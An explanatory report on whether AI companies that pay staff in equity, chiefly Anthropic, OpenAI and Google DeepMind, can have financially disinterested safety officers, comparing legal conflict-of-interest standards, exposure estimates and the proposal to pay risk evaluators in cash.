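# Can an AI company that pays its staff in equity have a financially disinterested safety officer?

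## How frontier AI developers pay their staff, and who makes the safety calls

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or its developer losing control of it. The frameworks define danger levels, and someone has to decide whether a model has reached one of them, or whether its safeguards are good enough to go ahead anyway. A threshold call is any such decision, and a safety officer is anyone whose job includes making threshold calls or formally recommending how they should go.

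Frontier developers pay nearly all their staff, including safety officers, partly in equity, meaning shares or other claims whose value depends on the value of the company. If a safety officer finds a model too dangerous to release, the company may lose months of revenue, and the officer's own wealth may shrink with it. A financially disinterested officer is one whose personal wealth does not rise or fall materially with the decision. People disagree about whether a company that pays in equity can have such an officer. Some would pay safety officers in cash, some would let them keep their equity, and others doubt that anyone on the payroll can qualify and would rather rely on outsiders.

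Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, between two large safety decisions. On 10 November, it disclosed in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold in its framework for AI speeding up AI research. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

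### From grant to money

Employees receive a cash salary and a grant of equity. The equity vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it gradually, typically over about four years and usually only while still employed. Someone who leaves halfway through keeps the half that has vested and loses the rest.

Grants take several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. An employee with options at $5 gains $78 a share if the price reaches $83, and nothing if it never rises above $5. A restricted stock unit is simpler, a promise to hand over one share on vesting, so it is worth something at any share price above zero. (Private companies often add a second condition, such as a listing, because tax falls due when the shares arrive and staff cannot easily sell private shares to pay it.)

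The form of equity affects how much an employee stands to lose. Suppose the share price falls by a tenth, from $83 to $74.70. A restricted stock unit loses a tenth of its value, and an old option to buy at $5 loses about 11%. But a recent hire's option to buy at $70 loses nearly two-thirds, because the gain from exercising it drops from $13 to $4.70. Two people working on the same evaluation can have quite different shares of their wealth depend on the result.

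OpenAI long gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits, where another company would have given them shares. Its business sat in a subsidiary controlled by a non-profit until October 2025, when a restructuring turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and the units became shares. The change matters less to a safety officer than it might seem, because staff could already sell their units to investors without waiting for the profits, at prices that followed the company's valuation, much as they now sell stock.

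Private shares have no public market, so staff mostly depend on the company to arrange a sale through a tender offer, in which employees sell vested shares to investors or back to the company. OpenAI has held several. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in a 2024 offer, $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a company valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion in an offer that closed by August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI bought the shares itself in the latest offer, whereas it had earlier brought in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank.

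More than 600 people took part in the October 2025 sale of OpenAI stock. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, or about $2.25 billion in all, a third of the total. The rest averaged roughly $8 million each. Because of the cap, a safety officer with more than $30 million in stock could not have sold all of it in that sale.

Many staff do not want to sell their shares. In Anthropic's employee share sale earlier in 2026, staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to spend. One likely reason, according to 金融界, is that some employees expected to make more by waiting for the listing. Even so, staff of the two companies had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). A long-serving employee's remaining stake therefore depends partly on how tender offers work and partly on the employee's own choice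 to keep shares.

A listing gives staff a public market for their shares, but they cannot sell them all at once. Under a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell for a set period, to avoid flooding the market. Anthropic allowed employees other than the co-founders to sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and a further 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. The amended filing of 10 November gives the earliest dates on which holders of restricted shares might resell them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had met its research threshold. A day after trading began, insiders still had billions of shares under lock-up, according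 to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Amodei announced the November pause after the first-day selling window had closed and before the next one opened, so any employee below founder rank who took part in the decision still held at least 90% of the stock they had held at the listing.

Securities law also bars employees from trading on important information that the public does not have, so listed companies usually confine staff sales to a few weeks after each earnings report. Some executives use a 10b5-1 plan, named after a US rule, to fix the dates, amounts and prices of their sales in advance. The sales then go ahead whatever the executive has learned since. 董 reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that in July 2026 Anthropic was discussing whether to require all employees to use such plans but had not decided. Such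 a requirement would be very unusual, since only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade exclusively through these plans.

Preset selling plans seem well suited to safety officers. Someone halfway through testing whether a model has crossed a danger level may well know things that would move the share price, and so has fewer chances than most colleagues to sell freely. A preset plan stops that person from selling just ahead of their own bad news, but they still have a financial interest in the safety decision because bad news would lower the value of the shares they haven't yet sold.

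### How much money is at stake

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is about $6 billion for the year, or 46% of the company's revenue. Google's stock pay, the nearest precedent, averaged about $250,000 per employee, adjusted for inflation, when the company went public in the early 2000s.

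Salaries for many advertised OpenAI jobs start a little above $200,000, so the average employee's equity is probably worth several times their cash pay. Safety jobs also come with equity. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who runs its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

The best figures for Anthropic measure the wealth that staff have built up over years, so they are not directly comparable with the OpenAI average, which covers a single year's grants. Fore reported that, at the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each.

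That mean is a poor guide to what any one person holds. The seven co-founders hold about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. It is unclear whether the $232 billion includes their stakes. If it does, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Excluding the 400 or more early hires who hold at least $100 million each, the remaining 4,900 or so average less than $11 million. If the $232 billion doesn't include the co-founders, those 4,900 or so average up to $39 million. Either way, that group includes both people who joined when the company was worth a few billion dollars and people who joined in the autumn of 2026 and have vested almost nothing. Start date probably predicts a person's stake better than job title does. A given safety officer's stake could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or hundreds of millions.

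The relevant measure for a threshold call is the decision-maker's exposure, the money they would lose if the call went against the company's commercial interest. Exposure is roughly the value of their holding multiplied by the percentage the call would take off the share price. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, but suppose, for illustration, that holding back a model for some months took 5% off Anthropic's value. A new hire with $500,000 of stock would lose $25,000, someone with the mean holding would lose $2.2 million, and a co-founder would lose about $1 billion.

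Ordinary trading can produce bigger swings than that. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on their second, a fall of 21%. Anyone who holds this stock is exposed to large paper losses from causes outside their control, but a holder who makes a threshold call can influence whether that call leads to a loss.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of very large listed companies. Their staff receive equity mainly as restricted stock units in Alphabet or Meta, which they can sell in ordinary trading windows once the units vest. Alphabet's share price depends on search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing as well as on its AI models, so a delayed model should cost a DeepMind researcher a smaller fraction of their holding than it would cost an Anthropic researcher.

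xAI has moved the same way. Its owner is now the rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and SpaceX itself listed in June 2026, so stock in the parent is a claim on launches and satellites too. This dilution helps, but only up to a point, since a small percentage of a very large grant can still be a lot of money.

### Anthropic: the two largest stakes at the end of the chain

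Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under the July 2026 version, the decision process begins with the company's own experts, who assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers what the models can do, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for weaknesses in the draft.

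The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models impose much of the risk anyway.

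Besides signing reports, the officer interprets the policy where the text is unclear, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles staff reports of noncompliance. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders, as is Amodei. Kaplan and Amodei, the two people who approve a Risk Report, both own about $19.9 billion of Anthropic stock at the offering price, though all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The experts who draft the report may hold a thousandth of that or less, so the people who make the final decision have the most money at stake.

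The co-founders have votes as well as money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, although the trust's power to elect most of the directors is separate from that vote. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" in the same filing, but it could not describe the two people who make the safety decisions that way.

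The policy has a strict conflict-of-interest rule for outside reviewers. The organisation reviewing a Risk Report, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in their reporting line must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The governance section, which defines the officer's duties, has no matching rule for the officer. Anthropic evidently thinks that owning its stock disqualifies an outsider from judging a Risk Report, but it does not apply that standard to the people who approve the report.

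Anthropic promises to share its full, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), also has sections on the review before a model goes into internal use and on a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The 200 employees can catch errors and concealment, but they are a weaker remedy for financial interest because they too are paid in Anthropic stock.

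All this matters more because a threshold call is closer to a forecast than a measurement. The threshold that Anthropic met in November concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's worked example, the baseline is a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which multiply to a ninefold effective increase in a year. Doubled progress would be something like 81-fold. No test produces that number, so somebody has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

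In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also clarified the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since July the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. The argument is sensible, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board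 approves them after consulting the trust. The same two people also decide what follows when a model nears the threshold.

They also have more discretion than the first version allowed. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic (2026) presented the February 2026 rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and outsiders can now see more of the reasoning behind them. Under the rewrite, Anthropic promises to delay in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

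Four months after the July revision, Anthropic declared the threshold met, which is evidence against the suspicion that its leaders had changed the threshold to avoid reaching it. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Oddly, in a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the determination covers where the research is heading. But some duties in the policy, such as mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply when a particular model crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading they would not yet apply to Mythos 5.2.

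Anthropic had mixed financial incentives when it volunteered the November determination nine days before its shares began trading. The disclosure might have put off some investors, but a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus invites lawsuits, and an investor who reads that AI is about to double the pace of Anthropic's research might well take it as a reason to buy.

The pause of 30 November is better evidence, because holding back products directly reduces sales and the man who announced it owned about $20 billion of the stock. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may be true, but neither the pause nor that record shows whether someone without the stock would have paused earlier.

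### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, preparedness staff run the evaluations and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then decides and may reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can halt a release.

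At OpenAI, the pattern of financial exposure is the reverse of Anthropic's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, owned no equity in the company as of February 2026 and drew a salary of $76,001 in 2024, Fore reported. Forbes put his wealth at $3.1 billion, from investments in companies such as Stripe, Reddit and the fusion firm Helion. OpenAI does pay stock to the staff below him who test the models and make recommendations. If Altman makes the final decision himself, he has less OpenAI stock than almost anyone who briefed him, but that would probably not be true of another executive he delegated the decision to.

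OpenAI does not publish what the members of the advisory group own. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. A public prospectus would have to show the stakes of directors and top executives, but probably not those of the preparedness staff, whose reading of the test results shapes every later step.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework. When tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, the lab draws up a response plan. The plan then goes for review to one or more of DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because the framework assigns the decision to these councils rather than to a named officer, it is harder than at Anthropic to say whose money is at stake. Alphabet must disclose the shareholdings of its directors and most senior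 officers, but council members below that rank do not report theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such a member holds millions of dollars in Alphabet stock or sold every share as soon as it vested, which is easy to do because the stock is publicly traded.

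## What counts as financially disinterested

A person is financially disinterested in a decision if their personal wealth does not rise or fall materially with it, so the same person can be disinterested in some decisions and not others. A Google DeepMind researcher with Alphabet stock may have almost no financial stake in the result of one biology test, but a considerable stake in whether Google's next flagship model ships on time.

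Personal wealth has to include money the person expects, such as unvested shares, as well as money they already have. It also has to include a spouse's money, or a safety officer could get round the definition by putting shares in the spouse's name. Gains matter as much as losses, because someone who would profit from a delay is no more disinterested than someone who would lose money by it.

Anthropic also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an "independent body" in its prospectus, which is a different claim. An independent person has no ties, financial or otherwise, that would lead them to defer to someone with an interest in the decision. An officer on a flat cash salary whose closest friend is the chief executive might be disinterested but not independent, and a stranger who owns a lot of the stock might have the opposite problem.

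Bias is a tendency to favor one conclusion, so neither word means unbiased. A co-founder with billions at stake might read the test results fairly, and a critic with no money in the industry might have decided before the tests began that the model was dangerous.

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with interests and ties because outsiders can check those but can rarely check for bias. When the SEC, the US securities regulator, amended its rules for auditors in 2020, it quoted a 1984 opinion in which the Supreme Court wrote that accurate accounts are not enough, because the public must also perceive them as accurate. Much the same applies when a safety officer decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, since hardly anyone outside the company can rerun the tests and people have to decide whether to trust those who ran them.

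### Three legal tests

No US law requires financial disinterest of the person who decides whether an AI model has crossed a safety threshold, but lawmakers have had to define the idea for company directors, auditors and government officials.

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's test for directors concerns deals in which a director or officer has a personal stake, such as the company buying a building from one of them. If the disinterested directors know the facts and approve such a deal, courts generally won't overturn it. Delaware overhauled this law on 25 March 2025, according to *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

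Under the amended section 144, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, a disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit, or the avoidance of a loss, that one would reasonably expect to impair the director's objectivity. The definition excludes benefits to the company or its stockholders generally. A director's million shares therefore don't count as a material interest, because when the price rises, every other stockholder gains in proportion.

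By that standard, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan would both be disinterested in a threshold call, despite owning billions of dollars of stock. The exclusion makes sense for its original purpose of protecting stockholders from directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense. A director who owns a lot of stock is, if anything, a better guardian of the other stockholders. But the worry about a threshold call is that stockholders as a group will gain while the public bears the risk, and the Delaware test doesn't count that kind of interest.

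The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an independent director as one who is not "beholden" to an interested party, and a disinterested director as one who has no financial interest in the specific deal. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence, the amended law presumes that the director is also disinterested in any deal they are not a party to. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.

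Delaware courts have begun to apply the new section. In a merger case, a judge allowed claims to go ahead against a conflicted chief executive and a director who had secretly negotiated a lucrative consulting deal. The judge found the other directors disinterested and dismissed them from the case. The courts are looking for private benefits of this kind, which a safety officer with ordinary employee stock doesn't have.

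The rule for auditors is far stricter. Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accountant loses independence by having any direct financial interest, even a single share, or a material indirect interest in a company they audit. The ban also covers bonds and options, and extends to the auditor's immediate family. It applies "at any point" during the engagement, so an auditor who sells the shares halfway through has still broken it.

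Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports is much like the auditor rule, and an employee paid in Anthropic stock could not meet either.

The best standard for a safety officer is probably the statute for federal officials. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they have a financial interest. Recommending, advising and investigating count as taking part. Applied to an AI company, the statute would cover the staff who test a model and write up the results as well as the executives who sign off. The statute also treats the interests of a spouse, a minor child or a prospective employer as the official's own.

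The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss, whatever the amount. For the restriction to apply, a decision must have a "direct and predictable" effect on that interest, which requires a close causal link and a real rather than speculative possibility that the interest will be affected. A safety officer's decision to hold back a flagship model would very likely have such an effect, but one that leads only to another round of tests might not.

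Without exceptions, this would disqualify an official over one share, so the regulation exempts small holdings:

| What the official is deciding | Largest exempt holding |
| --- | --- |
| A matter to which the company is a party | $15,000 |
| A matter that affects the company but to which it is not a party | $25,000 |
| A general rule that affects a whole industry | $25,000 in any one company, $50,000 in all |

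Officials must add their spouse's and minor children's shares to their own. The limit rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in March 2002, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002), and appears not to have changed since.

At Anthropic's offering price of $83, an official could hold 180 shares and still take part in a matter involving the company. If the price rose to $90, the official would have to sell some, step aside or ask for a waiver. The exemption covers only publicly traded stock, so it would not have covered even one Anthropic share before the company's listing, and it still does not cover OpenAI shares.

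Officials can also apply for individual waivers. For outside experts on advisory committees, the appointing official may certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, and the public can request a copy of the certification. An AI company could adopt this procedure if everyone competent to judge a model owned the company's stock. It would at least have to disclose the conflict in writing and explain why it was proceeding anyway.

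### Measuring exposure

A full measure of exposure has to include the risk of losing the job as well as the fall in the value of the equity. For a call that goes against the company's commercial interest:

**expected loss = H × d + p × C**

H is the value of the equity the officer holds or expects to receive, and d is the percentage by which an adverse call would reduce the company's value. The chance that the officer loses their job for making the call is p, and C is what losing it would cost them. The form of pay mainly affects H × d. Paying the officer in cash does not remove p × C, because they can still lose their salary.

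If d is again 5%, an employee with the mean Anthropic holding would lose H × d, or $2.2 million. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each co-founder has about 240 million shares. Each would lose about $1 billion, or about $200 million if we count only the fifth of the stock not pledged to charity.

For an employee with options, d is the percentage fall in the value of the options, which can be much larger than the percentage fall in the share price. If the options are to buy at $70 and the share price falls 5% from $83, d is 32%.

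d is also a net figure. A model that caused a disaster would cost the shareholders money too, so a call that headed one off might have a small d, or even a negative one. What matters for the officer's interest is how they expect the price to respond over the time that they will hold the stock.

It's harder to say how large an expected loss has to be before it is material. A co-founder who loses $1 billion still has nearly $19 billion, while a new hire who loses $25,000 might lose the deposit on a home. Measuring the loss as a share of the person's wealth doesn't help much, because many long-serving employees probably have most of their wealth in company stock and would all lose close to 5% of their wealth.

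The federal limit is a rough benchmark. An official with the maximum $15,000 in a company's stock would lose $750 if the stock fell 5%. An employee with the mean Anthropic holding would lose nearly 3,000 times as much, and d would have to be below 0.002% to reduce that loss to $750. Some cases will be borderline, such as a recent hire with a few months of vested stock, but most people who make threshold calls at Anthropic are unlikely to be among them.

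### Selling, hedging and blind trusts

The simplest way for a safety officer to become financially disinterested is to sell their shares. Under the federal rules, an official barred from a matter because of their shares may take part again after selling them. At an AI company, selling works only if the company also stops paying the officer in stock, since each new grant gives them a financial interest again.

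Unvested shares also belong in H, perhaps with a discount for the chance that the employee leaves before they vest. The employee can't sell them, so to remove them from H, either the employee has to give them up or the company has to exchange them for cash.

A new safety officer may also be unable to sell their stock right away. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that most Anthropic stockholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and the co-founders one of up to 365 days. Some shares are released earlier, but an employee who became a safety officer in December 2026 would have to wait until the spring to sell most of their stock. Tax is another deterrent, because company employees have no relief like that for federal officials, who may be able to defer the tax on their gains if their agency orders them to sell.

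An officer who can't sell their shares might try to hedge, which means buying a second asset that gains value when the shares fall. Suppose an officer with 10,000 shares at $83 buys put options, which give them the right to sell at $83 whatever the market price. If one of the officer's decisions lowers the share price by 5%, the shares lose $41,500 and the options make up the loss. But the officer would still profit from a decision that raised the price. To be disinterested, they would have to give up the gains as well, for instance by agreeing to sell the shares at a fixed price on a later date.

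Companies seldom let employees hedge their equity. Many listed companies forbid it because it undoes the incentive the stock was meant to create, and lock-up agreements usually forbid it too. A company could make an exception for safety officers, but paying them in cash would be simpler than giving them stock and letting them cancel its effect.

A blind trust doesn't immediately remove the officer's financial interest. The officer hands the shares to a trustee, who manages the money without telling the officer what the trust owns. But the officer knows what went in, and so has the same interest as before until the trustee sells the original shares and reports the sale. During a lock-up, the trustee can't sell them either.

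### Index funds and shares in rivals

An officer who sells the company's shares and buys a broad index fund will probably still own some of the company indirectly. Suppose Anthropic made up 2% of such a fund. An officer with $1 million in it would hold $20,000 of Anthropic and lose $1,000 if Anthropic's shares fell 5%. Federal officials may hold any amount in diversified funds, but an official with more than $50,000 in funds that concentrate on one industry cannot rely on the exemption from conflict-of-interest rules when deciding a matter that affects companies in that industry. The same distinction would suit safety officers, because a fund of AI and chip stocks is much closer to holding the employer's shares than a fund of the whole market is.

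Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive. If Anthropic holds back a model, OpenAI may win some of its customers, so an Anthropic officer with old OpenAI stock could profit from an overcautious decision. The federal regulation gives a similar example, in which a member of a Food and Drug Administration committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug and owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. The member may take part because the holding is under the $25,000 limit for companies that are not parties to the matter.

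It is probably fairly common for AI researchers to own stock in rival developers, since they move between companies and often keep their vested shares. A safety officer's financial interests in two rivals might partly cancel out. But the holdings would balance only by luck, and a finding that alarmed investors about AI in general could lower both share prices.

### Shares pledged to charity

The $200 million figure for each co-founder excludes the 80% they have pledged to give away. They still own that share, because they can change their minds. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, and Canelakes notes that they are not legally binding and that the timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided. The co-founders may well keep their word, but until they do, $1 billion is the better estimate of what each would lose.

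A binding pledge takes shares out of a person's own wealth. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee irrevocably pledged $1 million of stock, the charities would receive $4 million. If the share price then fell 5%, the charities would lose $200,000, but the employee would lose nothing on the pledged stock.

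Such an employee meets the definition as far as those shares go. But they presumably care about the charities, and because of the match, more money for those causes depends on Anthropic's share price than if they had kept the stock and planned to donate it later. Canelakes cites TechCrunch estimates that employees' pledges and the company's match together came to roughly $76 billion at $95 a share. An employee whose favourite causes depend on colleagues' pledges has a charitable reason to want a higher share price even if they own no stock.

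The federal rules partly address this problem. They treat an organisation's interests as an official's own if the official is one of its trustees, with an exemption for tax-exempt bodies whose unpaid trustees take no part in choosing investments. By analogy, a co-founder who gave stock to a family foundation and then helped manage its portfolio would still have an interest in a threshold call.

### A spouse's shares: Holden Karnofsky

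Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff", and the company confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for highly advanced AI. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he answered to Kaplan, who was already the Responsible Scaling Officer.

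Karnofsky was well qualified for the work. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risks, including those from AI, and had served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He had also known Anthropic's leaders for years. He was once roommates with Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, and he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged.

Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, has a co-founder's stake. If d is 5%, an adverse threshold call would cost her and Karnofsky's household about $1 billion, even if he took his whole salary in cash and never owned a share. Their financial interest has also grown, because Anthropic was valued at $60 billion when he joined and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

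His wife's shares would disqualify him under the federal test, which treats a spouse's interest as the official's own, and under the auditor test, which covers immediate family. They would not disqualify him under Delaware's definition, because all stockholders gain from a higher share price.

Karnofsky isn't independent either. Under the company's policy, recommendations go to Kaplan and to Karnofsky's brother-in-law, who then inform a board that Karnofsky's wife chairs. To stop a release, an adviser in his position would have to ask his family to accept a very large loss.

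Karnofsky publicly acknowledged the conflict before he took the job, while he was exploring work on AI safety standards. He said he regularly disclosed it at the start of meetings, and that it might limit him to advising without formal powers or even lead him to decide he couldn't work in the area. At the time, he said, his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and she had pledged none of her OpenAI equity.

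None of this shows that he has judged anything unfairly, and he was concerned about AI risk long before he had the fortune. It is unclear whether he counts as a safety officer, because writing a safety policy is a different job from deciding whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. But the wording of a threshold can largely determine which models cross it, so a company that wants financially disinterested people to make those decisions has reason to apply the same standard to the people who draft the policy.

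### Which arrangements pass

Take a safety officer with $2 million of company stock, half of it vested, and ignore the chance that they leave before the rest vests. A 5% fall would affect them as follows:

| Arrangement | Loss from a 5% fall | Financially disinterested? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps all the stock | $100,000 | No |
| Sells the vested half | $50,000 | No, but the interest is smaller |
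| Sells the vested half and swaps the rest for cash | None | Yes, if no new grants follow |
| Does the same and puts all $2 million in a broad index fund | About $2,000, if the company is 2% of the fund | Yes |
| Puts the vested half in a blind trust | $100,000 until the trustee sells | No |
| Buys put options on all of it | None, apart from the cost of the options | No, because the officer still gains from a rise |
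| Fixes the sale price of all of it in advance | None | Yes, where the company allows it |
| Makes a revocable pledge of 80% | $100,000 | No |
| Makes a binding pledge of the vested half | $50,000 | No, but the interest is smaller |
| Transfers the vested half to a spouse | $100,000 | No |

An officer who already holds this much stock can qualify as financially disinterested only with the company's cooperation. The company has to either replace the officer's unvested stock with cash and stop granting more stock, or permit a hedge that it would normally forbid.

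## The case for paying safety decision-makers in cash

A company could avoid most of these complications by never giving its safety officers stock. Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed this in a very short 2024 essay, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. His argument, with a point about cost that came up in the discussion below the essay, runs as follows:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release.
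2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. The people charged with raising the alarm therefore stand to lose huge sums if they raise it.
4. Paying those people in cash would remove the conflict, and there are few enough of them that it would cost the company little.

The first premise is true, but it is less clear who counts as an evaluator. When a reader asked, Scholl said evaluators were a much smaller group than the whole staff, most obviously company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

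Scholl's proposal would hardly change the financial exposure of leaders such as Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, because a pay policy governs future grants and they already own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. The proposal would do much more to reduce the exposure of the people who run the tests and draft the recommendations, especially recent hires who have vested little.

### Would the shares fall?

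A permanent halt would surely lower the value of Anthropic's equity, because investors are mostly paying for models that it hasn't built yet. The effect of a delay of a few months is less clear, because some customers will wait, and investors who learn that a model is dangerous also learn that it is very capable. So Scholl's second premise is strong for a decision to stop altogether but weaker for an ordinary decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

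A common reply is that a safety failure would hurt the share price too, so shareholders already have a reason to be careful. That is true, but it gives them much less reason than the public has. Let d be the percentage that holding back a model would take off the share price through lost sales alone, q the chance that releasing it causes a disaster, and L the share of the company's value that the disaster would destroy. Someone who cares only about their stock should

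**hold back if q × L > d**

Suppose d is 5% and the disaster would wipe out the company, so L is 100%. The stockholder should release the model unless the chance of disaster is above 5%.

The public would want to hold back at much lower odds. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 5% loss is $75 billion. If the disaster would do $15 trillion of damage, the expected damage passes $75 billion once q reaches 0.5%. The public would also lose whatever the model was worth to its users, which would raise that threshold somewhat. If q is between 0.5% and 5%, an officer thinking about their shares and an officer thinking about the public would make opposite decisions, because stockholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however bad the disaster is.

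L may also be well below 100% for an employee. If the harm took years to appear and the employee had sold half their stock by then, L would be 50%, and they would have a financial reason to hold back only if the chance of disaster was above 10%. Shares add no caution about a disaster that would kill everyone, because an officer paid in cash would die too.

The reply works better for smaller failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data. In those cases the company pays for most of the damage through lawsuits and lost business, so stockholders' interests are roughly the same as everyone else's.

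### Would the person raising the alarm lose money?

Safety staff who hold equity lose money by raising an alarm only if the alarm changes what the company does. Two members of the AI safety community, writing under the forum names habryka and TurnTrout, discussed this incentive in an online dialogue. TurnTrout was about to join Google DeepMind and wanted to make clear-headed decisions about research and deployment, without thinking that he might earn more from "societally risky plays". Several readers thought he was worrying too much. One said that Google's share price mostly followed the advertising business and the wider economy, and that the incentive was too diffuse to matter. Another, an executive working on safety at Google, said he basically never considered the share price in his normal work, except when speaking in public.

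The dialogue answered that a safety researcher should plan for success. TurnTrout might one day be close to the "stop button" for Google's AI research, and pressing it would greatly affect the stock.

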